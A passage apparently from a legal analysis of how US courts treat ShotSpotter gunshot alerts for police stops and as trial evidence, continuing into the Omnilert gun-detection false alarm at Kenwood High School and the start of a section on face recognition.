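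The federal appeals court in Washington upheld another stop in *United States v. Jones* (Pillard, 2021). Officers arrived a minute and a half after the dispatch and found Chauncey Jones alone on the block, walking quickly away. He ignored an officer who called out to him several times. He was wearing headphones, but the officer could not see them under his hood. Judge Cornelia Pillard contrasted the stop with one on New Year's Eve that the same court had rejected. In that case, officers had heard shots from several directions and stopped the first people they came across, a couple kissing in a parked car.

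*Mitchell v. United States* (Howard, 2024) had the opposite outcome. Two officers received an alert for a single shot at an address about a block and a half away. Neither had heard a shot, and nobody called 911. Within a minute, the police command centre "confirmed" that ShotSpotter had detected a gunshot, which apparently meant only that the centre had seen the alert too. A few minutes later, Maurice Mitchell cycled past in black clothes with his hood up. He flinched when he saw the patrol car and pedalled faster. The officers followed him to an apartment building, stopped him and saw a gun sticking out of a bag on his handlebar.

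The D.C. Court of Appeals ruled that the stop was unlawful. Judge John Howard wrote that an alert may contribute to reasonable suspicion, but that the "universe of potential suspects" was too large after several minutes. If being near a recent alert were enough, police could stop almost anyone in the neighbourhood. The officers had never gone to the address in the alert, and a colleague who did found other people in the area and no apparent emergency.

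### How the question of reliability disappears

The prosecution has to justify a stop, but none of these decisions required it to prove that ShotSpotter was reliable. In Funderburk's case, the officers had heard the shots themselves. Chauncey Jones conceded that the officers who stopped him had good reason to believe someone had fired a gun, so Pillard only had to decide whether they could reasonably suspect him. Mitchell won without showing that the alert was wrong.

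Avan Nimmer's lawyer conceded even more. Asked at the Wisconsin Supreme Court hearing whether he disputed ShotSpotter's reliability, he said no, and added that the system could now tell firecrackers from gunshots. In June 2019, Milwaukee police reached the site of four reported shots within a minute of the alert and saw only Nimmer. He doubled his pace, turned his left side away from an officer and dug around at his waist. Police found that he was carrying a pistol. All seven justices upheld the stop. Justice Rebecca Bradley's opinion for the court, joined in this part by three others, listed ShotSpotter's "reliable reports of gunfire" as the first of five facts supporting it.

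The officer also testified that he had responded to more than a thousand alerts and found the system "pretty accurate". His experience was better evidence of how often he found something when he responded than of how often the alerts were correct.

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022) urges defence lawyers not to make this concession again. It argues that lower courts are not bound by the claims of accuracy because only three justices accepted them. That reading is generous, since four justices joined the list of facts. Still, a finding based on one lawyer's concession should not stop the next defendant from disputing it. Dallet, writing for herself and two colleagues, cited the Chicago inspector general's figures as good reason to doubt the system, but did not decide the issue because Nimmer had not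 raised it.

Bradley and two other justices would also have accepted weaker grounds for a stop when police are investigating something as dangerous as a shooting. The court that decided Rickmon's case takes a similar approach. The argument for it is that a gunman may shoot again while officers look for better evidence. But an untested alert then counts twice, first as evidence of a shooting and then as a reason to require less evidence of who did it. If a reviewer mistakes a firecracker for a gun, the error produces a false report of a shooting and also makes it easier to stop someone for it. Dallet objected on the different ground that the ordinary rule for stops already takes account of the danger of guns.

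Unlike Nimmer, Rickmon tried to dispute the system's reliability. Acting without a lawyer, he argued that Peoria police had no records of how many alerts were false. Flaum agreed that the evidence did not show how often the alerts were wrong. But Rickmon had been able to question a police witness about this and had not taken the challenge further. The 911 calls also supported the alerts. Flaum left the question for a case in which a single alert is the only evidence.

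A defendant in such a case would need records that the company or the police hold. Merritt Jones sought them in Illinois, in *People v. Jones* (Burke, 2023). At 10:15 one morning in November 2021, ShotSpotter detected a sound near a Chicago park that a reviewer classified as a single gunshot. Responding officers stopped Jones's car after seeing it make a U-turn and drive through the park. They found no gun but arrested him for drunk driving. His subpoenas to the company contained 41 requests for documents. The company answered 22 and contested the rest.

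The company argued that its internal records were irrelevant because the officers had not known their contents. This argument has some merit, because reasonable suspicion depends on what officers know at the time. But if courts accepted it, police could act on any source's information as long as they learned nothing about its accuracy. Jones's lawyers replied that police may rely on information from others only if it is reliable. The trial judge said that if prosecutors meant to rely mainly on the alert, "then the question is was the alert or the system reliable?" She added that the police department was treating alerts as reliable by sending officers to stop cars because of them.

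The judge ordered the company to hand over its procedures for reviewing sounds and the training records, with names removed, of the reviewers who had handled this one. She also ordered records of sounds in Chicago that it had reclassified in the three months before and after the stop, and calibration logs for the sensors involved. The company also had to produce any studies of the system's performance in Chicago or confirm in writing that none existed. She did not make it disclose its software. The company refused to comply, so the judge held it in contempt and fined it $50, a formality that allowed it to appeal.

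The appeals court upheld the order, giving Jones a chance to test ShotSpotter, and cancelled the fine. Bloomberg Law's *ShotSpotter Must Hand Over Data in Illinois Criminal Case* (2023) quotes the court as saying that, on the record before it, the alert was "the only reason" police had stopped the car. The court gave no opinion on whether ShotSpotter was reliable and did not decide whether the stop was lawful.

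Even so, the decision gives prosecutors a reason to play down the alert. They can more easily argue that its accuracy doesn't matter when the stop seems to depend more on other facts. In the trial court, they had argued that officers stopped Jones because he had blocked the park driveway and turned away from them, not because of ShotSpotter.

### How likely is it that the person fired?

A simple calculation shows why it does matter. If everyone at the scene is equally suspicious, the chance that a particular person fired is:

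precision × chance that the shooter is still there ÷ number of people present

Suppose two people are present and there is an even chance that the shooter is still there. The earlier estimates of precision range from 13%, if New York police had found evidence of every real shooting, to the 97% that SoundThinking claims. The chance that a given one of the two fired is then about 3% (0.13 × 0.5 ÷ 2) at the lowest precision and about 24% at the highest. These are not estimates of the chance that Foster fired, because the even chance is an assumption and nobody has published a precision figure for Pittsburgh.

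Dougherty quoted the US Supreme Court's statement that reasonable suspicion "falls considerably short" of 51% accuracy. A 24% chance might well satisfy that standard, since police would stop about four people for every shooter they found. At 3%, they would stop about 31, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires suspicion of a particular person. The Supreme Court has not set a minimum percentage, but these two results differ only because of precision, and no court in Foster's case heard evidence about it.

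The calculation leaves out some things judges can properly consider. Police may stop someone they suspect of helping the shooter, and Dougherty noted that a driver and passenger often act together. If suspicion of either person in the car is enough to stop both, the figures double to about 6.5% and 48.5%.

Evasive behaviour can also raise the odds. If it is three times as common among people who have just fired a gun as among everyone else, the 24% chance becomes 49%, but the 3% chance becomes only 9%. The true ratio is unknown and may be small in neighbourhoods where many innocent people avoid the police.

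A matching 911 call makes it more likely that there was a shooting at all. In Durham, police confirmed alerts that had a matching 911 call about five times as often as alerts that didn't. This is a good reason to treat the stops of Rickmon and Chauncey Jones differently from stops based on an alert alone, even though callers can be wrong too.

Chicago's records offer a rough comparison with these invented cases. After alerts that the inspector general could link to stops, officers recovered a gun about once for every 11 people they stopped. Some of the guns had probably not been fired, and some shooters had probably hidden theirs, so this ratio doesn't measure how often police stopped the right person. But it suggests that most of the people they stopped had not fired a gun.

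Judges seldom hear from people whom police search and release, because those people have no evidence to suppress, so every defendant discussed here either had a gun or faced drunk-driving charges. In Chicago, officers made no arrest after more than three-quarters of the alerts that led to stops. Gee (2022) argues in *Bang!* that police use ShotSpotter to create reasonable suspicion where there is none, and that courts often defer to officers whose hunches prove correct.

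## Can an alert be used as evidence at trial?

US judges have often let juries hear ShotSpotter evidence, but they disagree about whether anyone must first show that the system works. Much depends on how lawyers present the evidence. A prosecutor can play a recording of the noise and let jurors decide what made it, show them a report generated by the company's computers, or call a company analyst to testify that the noise was gunfire. An analyst who gives that opinion must satisfy the rules for expert witnesses, which judges often don't apply to the recording or the computer report.

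Prosecutors at trial must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the reasonable suspicion the officer needed in Foster's case. They may use ShotSpotter to prove that someone fired a gun, where it happened and how many shots there were.

### What the evidence has to satisfy

Evidence must first be relevant, which under the federal rules means having any tendency to make a disputed fact more or less probable. That is a very low bar. How much a recording should change a juror's mind depends on a ratio of two probabilities:

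odds of a gunshot after hearing the recording = odds before × (chance of such a sound if there was a gunshot ÷ chance of such a sound if there was not)

Suppose a juror starts with even odds, and the sensors would record a real shot 90% of the time. If some other noise would produce a similar sound only 5% of the time, the odds rise to 18 to 1. If another noise would do so 60% of the time, they rise to just 1.5 to 1. Both recordings are relevant, but one proves far more than the other. (The numbers are invented.)

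The party offering the evidence must also authenticate it by giving jurors enough reason to believe that it is what the party claims. For a recording, this usually means showing where it came from and that nobody altered it.

Expert testimony must meet a stricter test. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), which some states still follow, the expert's method must be generally accepted among scientists in the field. Federal courts and most states follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) or a similar standard. Those courts consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether other scientists have reviewed it and what standards govern its use.

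Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that it is true. Judges generally exclude it because nobody can question the speaker, with many exceptions, including one for routine business records. Criminal defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), this right has covered "testimonial" statements, which are roughly those made mainly to prove something in a prosecution.

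These requirements apply differently to a machine and to an analyst:

| Requirement | Machine's output | Company analyst's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Almost always met | Almost always met |
| Authentication | Someone must show where the output came from, and may have to show that the process is accurate | The analyst can explain how the company made and stored the recording |
| Expert reliability | Judges may never consider it, because the rules were written for witnesses | The analyst must be qualified and use a reliable method |
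| Hearsay | Some courts say there is none, because no person made a statement | Live testimony is not hearsay, but a written report or an absent colleague's conclusion may be |
| Confrontation | There may be nobody to cross-examine | The defence can question the analyst, and may be entitled to question an absent colleague too |

The test for expert testimony is the hardest for ShotSpotter evidence to meet, because nobody has published its reviewers' error rate. A prosecutor may therefore do better without an expert. Calling one can also raise a confrontation problem. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that when an expert repeats an absent analyst's findings to support an opinion, those findings are in effect presented to the jury as true. If they are testimonial, the defendant has a right to confront the analyst.

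### How a "helicopter" became five gunshots

In Rochester, New York, prosecutors used ShotSpotter evidence to support a charge that Silvon Simmons had tried to kill a police officer. On the evening of 1 April 2016, Simmons was returning from a shop in his neighbour's grey Chevrolet Impala. Officer Joseph Ferrigno, who was looking for a suspect linked to a similar car, pulled up and shone a spotlight on it. Simmons ran towards his back yard. Ferrigno chased him and fired four shots, three of which hit him.

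Ferrigno said Simmons had fired first. Simmons said he had no gun, and that he ran because he did not realise the man pointing a gun at him was a police officer. Police found a pistol a few feet from where he fell, but the DNA on it did not match his. Two civilian witnesses said they heard only four shots. Evidence of a fifth shot would support Ferrigno's account.

ShotSpotter had not sent an alert. The software detected three sounds and labelled them "Helicopter", according to *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2023), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York in Simmons's later civil suit. A setting called "squelch mode" stopped the software from notifying police.

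That night, Mark Wiater of the Rochester police contacted the company. Robert Bresler, a company employee, listened to the audio, changed the label to "Multiple Gunshots" and raised the count from three to four. The company recorded the reason for the new label as "per customer". Wiater also asked the company to check a longer stretch of audio "for additional shots". Bresler found another sound about two seconds before the others and identified it as a gunshot. The next morning, chief executive Ralph Clark approved releasing the longer recording. A week after the shooting, Paul Greene, the employee who often testifies for the company, counted five shots in a forensic report.

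Bresler was right to overrule the software about the four shots, since everyone agrees that Ferrigno fired them. But police had already told the company about the shooting, and reviewers of ordinary alerts do not have that information. Nobody had comparable evidence of what made the fifth sound. Wiater never told Bresler how many shots he expected, even when Bresler seems to have asked. Still, Bresler knew that police wanted him to look for more, and such a request can affect how someone hears an ambiguous sound.

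At Simmons's criminal trial in October 2017, Greene testified that the sounds were gunshots. The jury acquitted Simmons of attempted aggravated murder, attempted aggravated assault and one weapons charge, but convicted him of possessing a loaded gun. In February 2018, the trial judge set aside that conviction and ruled that jurors should not have heard the recording or Greene's opinion.

The judge's reasons included the lack of a pretrial hearing on Greene's expert testimony. Simmons had also not received records he had subpoenaed, which his lawyer needed to cross-examine Greene effectively. Prosecutors then said that without the ShotSpotter evidence, they could not prove Simmons had a loaded gun, and the judge dismissed the charges. Simmons had been in custody throughout the proceedings.

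### What the Second Circuit decided

Simmons sued the city, several police officers, the company and Greene, alleging that they had conspired to fabricate the fifth shot. In September 2023, Judge Frank Geraci dismissed the claims against the company and Greene. He found no evidence that anyone had altered the audio or deliberately mislabelled the sound. At most, Simmons's evidence could show that the company had made a mistake. The decision did not establish that the first sound was a gunshot.

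The claims against the city and two officers went to trial in April 2024. Before the trial, Geraci (2024) ruled in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* that jurors could hear the recording but company employees could not give an expert opinion on whether it contained gunshots. The defence had not named Greene as an expert witness, so he could testify only to facts, such as how he had prepared his report. Geraci also excluded a technical report by the gunshot acoustics specialist Robert Maher, whom nobody planned to call as a witness.

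The jury found for the city and the officers on every claim. Simmons appealed, arguing that the recording was like a blurry photograph that people could interpret differently. On 23 June 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the verdict in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2025). The judges said that a jury should hear the recording precisely because it was open to interpretation. Ferrigno had fired only four shots, so an earlier sound that a reasonable juror could take for a gunshot made it more likely that Simmons had fired first.

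The judges also thought Greene had adequately authenticated the recording. He explained how the system stores audio and said the files' metadata showed no changes before he analysed them. Simmons's lawyer had been free to question him about the "Helicopter" label and the original count of three. In the court's view, any doubts about the system's accuracy affected how much weight the evidence deserved, not whether the jury could hear it.

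In *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, published by SoundThinking, Clark and Dooher call this a "sharp, unambiguous ruling" and tell critics that they were wrong. The decision is much narrower than that. It is a summary order, which sets no precedent, and the judges were deciding only whether Geraci had abused his discretion. They did not find that ShotSpotter was reliable or that the first sound was a gunshot. They also distinguished the state judge's earlier decision partly because Greene, SoundThinking's expert, had not been allowed to give an expert opinion this time.

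That opinion reached the jury anyway. Greene called the noises gunshots in his report and sometimes called them "shots" in his testimony. Simmons's lawyer did not object, and brought up the company's reclassification himself to attack Greene's credibility. The appeals court would not let Simmons complain about a tactic that had failed.

Leaving the decision to jurors is reasonable in one respect, because they could compare the disputed sound with four known gunshots on the same recording, which a reviewer usually can't do. But another gun fired from a different spot may not sound like those four. Without expert evidence, jurors had to make the same judgment as the company's analyst, with no training and no information about how often such judgments are wrong.

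### Why the seventh bang mattered in Oakland

In September 2018, an undercover officer in Oakland, California, watched Kawan Hardy run into the street and fire at a passing car. A shop's surveillance video and six bullet casings supported his account, so prosecutors did not need ShotSpotter to prove that Hardy had fired a gun. But the most serious charge required them to prove that the gun was a semi-automatic, and they had no gun to show the jury. The officer had heard "six or seven" shots. According to the trial evidence, a revolver could fire no more than six, so the seven bangs on the ShotSpotter recording were evidence that the gun was a semi-automatic.

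Hardy's lawyer asked for a hearing on whether the technology was scientifically reliable. The prosecutor told the judge "I'm not purporting it to be shots" and said he wanted the recording mainly to explain why police had gone to the scene. The judge admitted the recording without the hearing. The prosecutor then introduced it through the undercover officer, who testified that ShotSpotter tells police "how many rounds were fired". The prosecutor played it again in his closing argument. The jury convicted Hardy of assault with a semi-automatic firearm, which accounted for 19 years of his sentence of 19 years and eight months.

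The California Court of Appeal reversed that conviction in *People v. Hardy* (2021). The judges ruled that before admitting the evidence, the trial court should have held a hearing, under California's version of the *Frye* test, on whether ShotSpotter could reliably prove the number of shots. They required this even though no expert had testified, which makes it harder for prosecutors to avoid a reliability test by presenting the evidence through a police officer. They did not decide that ShotSpotter was unreliable, and they allowed the trial court to reinstate the conviction if the evidence passed.

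A useful hearing would have to examine how often the system counts an echo or another noise as a shot. Evidence that it misses a few shots, as the live system did in the Pittsburgh test, would not help Hardy, because missed shots could only make the true number higher than the seven recorded. A system could be very good at detecting gunfire and still not be reliable enough to distinguish six shots from seven.

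### A reviewer whom nobody could question

Pennsylvania's courts were more willing to admit the evidence. In December 2018, Alyssa Houston told Pittsburgh police that her former boyfriend, Angelo Weeden, had blocked a friend's car and shot at it as she and the friend escaped. Both heard four shots, and police found what looked like two bullet holes in the car but no casings. Weeden's witnesses said he had been with them that evening.

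At Weeden's trial, prosecutors gave the jury an "Investigative Lead Summary", a ShotSpotter report that put two gunshots near the scene at 7:43 p.m. Detective Richard Baumgart, who introduced it, told jurors that the company's reviewers have hundreds of hours of training. On cross-examination, he said he believed someone had reviewed these sounds, but he did not know for a fact and could not say who. The jury convicted Weeden, and the judge sentenced him to 10 to 20 years in prison.

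In *Commonwealth v. Weeden*, a state appeals court decided that the summary was not hearsay, reasoning that only a person can make a hearsay statement and that a computer had generated this document (Pellegrini, 2021). The court compared the summary with data from a GPS tracker. The state's Supreme Court later held in *Commonwealth v. Wallace* that GPS data was not hearsay either (Todd, 2023). The comparison works for the time and location in an alert, which software calculates, but less well for the claim that the sound was gunfire, which a reviewer normally has to approve.

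When Weeden's case reached the Supreme Court, the justices considered only his right to confront witnesses. Todd (2023), in *Commonwealth v. Weeden*, compared the summary to a 911 call. She reasoned that its data were not testimonial because the system had recorded them to help police respond to an emergency, before anyone suspected Weeden. The company produced the summary more than six months later, during the prosecution, but Todd considered this no different from copying an old 911 recording onto a disc. She held that Weeden could no longer challenge ShotSpotter's reliability because he had not done so at trial. She left open whether a statement made entirely by a machine could ever trigger the right to confrontation.

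In *Commonwealth v. Weeden*, Justice David Wecht (2023) objected to the idea that Weeden had nobody to confront, concluding that a reviewer had listened to the sounds and could have testified. The summary listed a reviewer's email address. It also had three audio files but only two gunshots, so Wecht inferred that the reviewer had rejected one of three sounds. That inference may be wrong, because in Simmons's case the company had three sets of clips that each contained the same five sounds, apparently from different sensors. But the email address and the company's description of its process still support Wecht's main point. He joined the decision only because he thought US Supreme Court precedent required it.

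Baumgart had relied partly on the reviewers' training to vouch for the system at trial. But the appeals court then treated the summary as something no person had made, so Weeden could not question the person whose judgment supposedly made it trustworthy.

The decision also makes it easier to use a less carefully checked document. The company warned in a disclaimer on the summary that its forensic engineers had not reviewed the data and that police should use it only for "initial investigative purposes". A later forensic report is reviewed more closely, but because an analyst prepares it for investigators or a court, a judge is more likely to treat it as testimonial and require the analyst to appear. Prosecutors who have both may prefer the summary because they can use it without calling a witness from the company.

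Justice Kevin Brobson also had doubts, writing in *Commonwealth v. Weeden* that he was not "entirely at ease" with admitting the summary over the hearsay objection, given the evidence of human involvement (Brobson, 2023). He suggested that the court's rules committee study computer-generated evidence. Justice Dougherty, who later wrote the majority opinion in *Foster*, joined him.

### How far the court record goes

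Other courts have split along similar lines. Todd mentions *People v. Robinson* (2022), in which an Illinois appeals court held that a trial judge had wrongly admitted a ShotSpotter summary. The prosecution had conceded that the summary was testimonial. By contrast, Nebraska's Supreme Court upheld the use of ShotSpotter evidence in *State v. Hill* (2014), after applying a test similar to *Daubert*.

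Some judges have looked for a compromise. In February 2024, a judge in Washington, D.C., let a ShotSpotter expert testify in the murder trial of Tierra Posey but limited the testimony. Posey was acquitted the next month, according to D.C. Witness' *Judge Limits Expert Testimony in a Murder Case*. The acquittal does not show what jurors thought of ShotSpotter, since they may have doubted the charges for other reasons.

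SoundThinking has claimed that courts have admitted its evidence in about 200 cases, and in 2023 Max put the number at more than 200 criminal trials. The count shows that judges often allow the evidence, but not that they have often found it reliable. Some defence lawyers do not object, some judges do not hold a hearing, and a judge who admits the evidence may be relying on another judge's decision, made without examining it closely. A more useful count would include only cases in which the defence had its own expert and access to the company's records.

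Max argues that ShotSpotter evidence "should play no role in the criminal justice system" until independent oversight establishes its error rates. His argument is strongest against an analyst's claim that an ambiguous sound was a gunshot. A complete ban would go too far, because a recording can also help a defendant. If the Rochester audio had clearly contained only Ferrigno's four shots, Simmons would have had good reason to play it to the jury. Courts could admit an authenticated recording without accepting the company's interpretation of it.

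### When the records are trade secrets

A reliability hearing is of little use if SoundThinking can withhold the records the defence needs by calling them trade secrets. The company has a legitimate interest in keeping its software from competitors such as Flock Safety. But a judge can let defence experts examine confidential material under a protective order, which forbids them to share it or use it for anything else.

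The law professor Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that protective orders are enough to safeguard trade secrets, and that companies should have no special privilege to withhold them in criminal cases. A New Jersey appeals court took a similar approach in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a dispute over DNA-analysis software. It ordered the developer to give defence experts access to the source code, under a protective order, so that they could prepare for a *Frye* hearing.

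For ShotSpotter, test results, corrected classifications and reviewers' performance records may be more important to disclose than source code. Source code could help experts find a programming error, but it would not show how often a tired reviewer mistakes a firecracker for a gun. Disclosing the records would also reveal less about the software. The Illinois judge in Merritt Jones's case made much the same distinction between the company's records and its software.

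### Should a machine count as a witness?

Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that courts need rules for machines whose output jurors have to take on trust. Just as a human witness may lie, misremember or speak unclearly, software can mislead because of poor design, bad data or output that hides its uncertainty. An oath has no effect on a computer, so Roth proposes other safeguards, including disclosure before trial, access for defence testing and the use of earlier outputs to challenge later ones.

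Simmons's lawyer used the "Helicopter" label in that last way, much as he might have confronted a witness with an earlier, contradictory account. Roth's safeguards suit ShotSpotter's software well, but a person usually makes the final classification. The defence would therefore need both to test the software for errors in its calculations and to question the reviewer about how they turned a doubtful sound into a confirmed one.

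In August 2025, a committee of the US federal courts proposed a more limited change, draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707, for public comment. The rule would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. A judge could admit the output only if it met the reliability standards for experts in Rule 702, the federal rule that incorporates *Daubert*. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule was not in force in late 2026, and under the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

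The draft rule would not cover an output presented by a human expert, because Rule 702 already applies to that expert's testimony. The test is in principle the same either way, but a judge may pay more attention to the expert's experience than to the software behind the opinion. Greene could describe the hundreds of incidents he had analysed without knowing how many he had classified correctly. A human expert could make an untested output look reliable unless the judge asks for tests of both the software and the people who classify its sounds.

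The rule would matter more in a case like Weeden's, where a police detective introduced a computer report. It might not cover a recording played on its own, as in Simmons's civil trial, because a recording contains no conclusion about what made the sound. Prosecutors might also argue that a ShotSpotter alert is not machine-generated because a reviewer approved it. But then the alert would contain a person's statement, and they would have to deal with the hearsay rule. They could no longer call the alert a machine's work to avoid the hearsay rule and a person's work to avoid this one.

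Rule 707 would bind only federal courts, but most shootings are prosecuted in state courts. States often copy federal evidence rules but do not have to. California already requires the kind of hearing that Hardy was denied.

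## Do alerts from gun-detecting cameras and face recognition go the same way?

They often do. In the best-documented failures of both technologies, people passed on a machine's suggestion without its caveats, and police then acted as if someone had seen a gun or recognised a face. But these technologies differ from gunshot detection in two important ways. Anyone can look at a camera image again, whereas even a specialist may be unsure what caused a recorded bang. And a face-recognition match points to a particular person, so a mistake can put someone innocent in jail, although police also have more to check, such as where that person was at the time.

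### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Omnilert, a Virginia company, makes software that searches footage from existing security cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland introduced it in 2023 and had it in every school by spring 2024, using more than 7,000 cameras, according to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

People check a flagged image twice. Omnilert's monitoring team looks first, much as ShotSpotter's reviewers do, and forwards anything it thinks may be a gun. Trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and some other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

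On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School, waiting for a ride home after football practice. At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert sent an alert. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the image "closely resembled a gun being held", so the monitoring team "verified and forwarded" it within seconds.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police. By 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a facilitator from the police department had reviewed and cancelled it. A second text message announced the cancellation.

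The principal missed that message. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the inspector general's report, she opened the link in the first text, watched the video, paused it to enlarge the image and tried to contact the safety staff. At 7:17, she reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.

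The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes officers rushing in with guns drawn, ordering several people to the ground, and handcuffing and searching Allen. They found no gun. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

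Allen and three other current and former students sued on 17 November 2026, in *Allen v. Omnilert*. No court has tested their allegations. They say police handcuffed and searched all four of them, and that the principal had sent the resource officer a screenshot from the original alert, which the officer forwarded to the police (*Omnilert Litigation*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students). In its timeline, the district says only that the principal "reported the alert".

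### What disappeared at each handover

The principal received the cancellation on her phone but did not mention it in her report to the officer. The inspector general's staff thought that someone zooming in on the image on a phone could miss the second text. That explanation is most plausible if she was already watching the video when the cancellation arrived, within two minutes of the alert. But the students allege that she opened the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, when both messages should have been on her phone. The timing affects how much the design of the messages is to blame.

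The rules may not have been clear to the principal either. A district spokesperson first said she had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, then clarified that administrators should deal directly with central security staff. The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it gave investigators no attendance logs. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the students' claim that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That seems too strong, since the district had a protocol and three people followed it correctly. But someone sent what looks like a picture of an armed student may well feel obliged to call the police, whatever the alert's official purpose.

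The police department also had the information it needed. One of its staff had helped to cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first patrol officer arrived, and ten had received the notification. But the report that sent officers to the school came through the resource officer and the precinct, and nobody who handled it appears to have checked it against what their colleagues already knew.

The uncertainty had started to disappear earlier. The complaint alleges that the software's confidence that it had found a gun was 90%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Even if that is correct, it did not mean there was a 90% chance of a gun. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts sent since 2023 had required staff to notify the police. Omnilert's reviewers thought the object looked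 like a gun. Patrol officers then received a report of a person with a weapon.

According to that report, officers went looking for a "suspicious person", although nobody had observed suspicious behaviour. The software had not judged anyone's behaviour either, and the district stresses that its alerts are "based on objects, not individuals".

The district's description of the police call does not mention a camera or software. Officers who got a call from a school's own police officer could easily have thought that someone there had seen a gun, when the only source was an image that safety staff had already rejected. It isn't clear how much each officer knew on the way, but at least one understood at the scene what had happened. In body-camera footage quoted by Fox News, an officer tells the students that the system "picked it up as a gun" and adds, "AI's not the best." The students allege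 that officers mentioned Omnilert only after searching them.

The police department said its officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That may be a fair defence of the officers who arrived first, but the department could have corrected that information before they set out.

According to the complaint, as Bot Mutiny describes it, a corporal also thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". In the Pennsylvania and Wisconsin cases described earlier, judges treated moving away from officers as a reason for suspicion. If one of the students had panicked and run, his reaction to the false alert might have looked like evidence that the alert was correct.

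### A second look at the picture

After the search, several officers examined the image and concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon. They also traced the object to a rubbish bin, where they found chip bags. The officers were biased because they had just searched Allen and found no gun. But the district's safety staff had reached the same conclusion in less than two minutes, without knowing the result of a search.

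Patrol officers answering a ShotSpotter alert can't normally do this, because they receive only the reviewer's conclusion. An image of a supposed gun is also much easier to judge than a bang, though people can still disagree. Omnilert's spokesman said most people would think the object looked like a gun, even if they knew it wasn't one. Allen, who saw the image that evening, said it looked like a bag of chips. The company refused to release the image, citing its privacy policy, so the public cannot judge who was right.

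The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program had done "what it was supposed to do", which was to send an alert for people to examine. After the students sued, Omnilert apologised to them but defended itself with a similar argument. It pointed out that school staff had cancelled the alert within about two minutes and said, "That is exactly why human review matters" (WCBM, *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company*, 2026).

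The argument is half right. The district's reviewers caught an error that Omnilert's reviewers had approved, which is good evidence that a second check can help. But both groups reviewed the same event and only one got it right, so human review alone was not enough. The correct decision also did not help the students, because a principal who had not seen it could still set off a police response.

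Another Maryland school district, Charles County, sends the alerts only to its school security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs that team, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that limiting the number of recipients can prevent miscommunication. He also said his district had had no false positives. It would be surprising if the software had never made a mistake there, so he may have meant that no false positive had led to a police response.

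### How often the cameras are wrong

The students' complaint describes more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in Baltimore County as false positives. The inspector general found only that fewer than 1% required notifying law enforcement. A toy gun or a police officer's holstered pistol could cause an alert that needed no police response, even though the software had found something that looked like a gun or was one. Critics of ShotSpotter have made a similar mistake by treating every unconfirmed alert as false. Still, most of the Omnilert alerts were probably wrong, because guns are rare in schools.

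Omnilert has an obvious reason to tolerate many false alerts, since it says that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". But a system that sends thousands of unnecessary alerts can still miss a real gun. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* reports that Omnilert was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 but sent no alert before a student was shot there. The company said the gunman was too far from the cameras. A survivor sued it in May 2026.

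People have offered several explanations for the Kenwood alert. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. An officer at the scene guessed that the way the students were eating had triggered the alert. The inspector general concluded that the software reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an "unidentified item" near his hip or pocket, and did not identify the bag itself as a threat. Nobody has published a test showing which of these features caused the error.

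The inspector general also said the system "did not show any bias", because it analyzes objects and not a person's race or gender. That reasoning is weak, because software can make more mistakes about people with dark skin without recording their race, for example if it is worse at distinguishing a dark hand from a dark object. To check for bias, investigators would need to compare how often the system wrongly flags students of different races. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the students had been white, a question that examining the software could not answer.

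The county had another false alarm after the Kenwood incident. In November 2025, an Omnilert alert prompted a police search at Parkville High School, according to Hoodline (2025). Police moved students while they investigated, then gave the all-clear.

### How a face match becomes an identification

Police usually use face recognition later, when they have a picture of a suspect but no name. They submit the picture, such as a still from a security camera, and software converts the face into numbers that describe it. The software compares these numbers with those for other photos, often police mugshots or driving-licence pictures, and ranks the most similar faces. An examiner chooses a candidate from the list. The right person may not be in the database, in which case even the best candidate is an innocent person who looks similar.

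A detective may then put the candidate's photo in a lineup with five others and show it to a witness. If the witness picks the candidate, the detective can write that a witness identified the suspect. This may not be independent confirmation, because the software chose the candidate for his resemblance to the person in the picture, and the witness may have picked him for the same reason.

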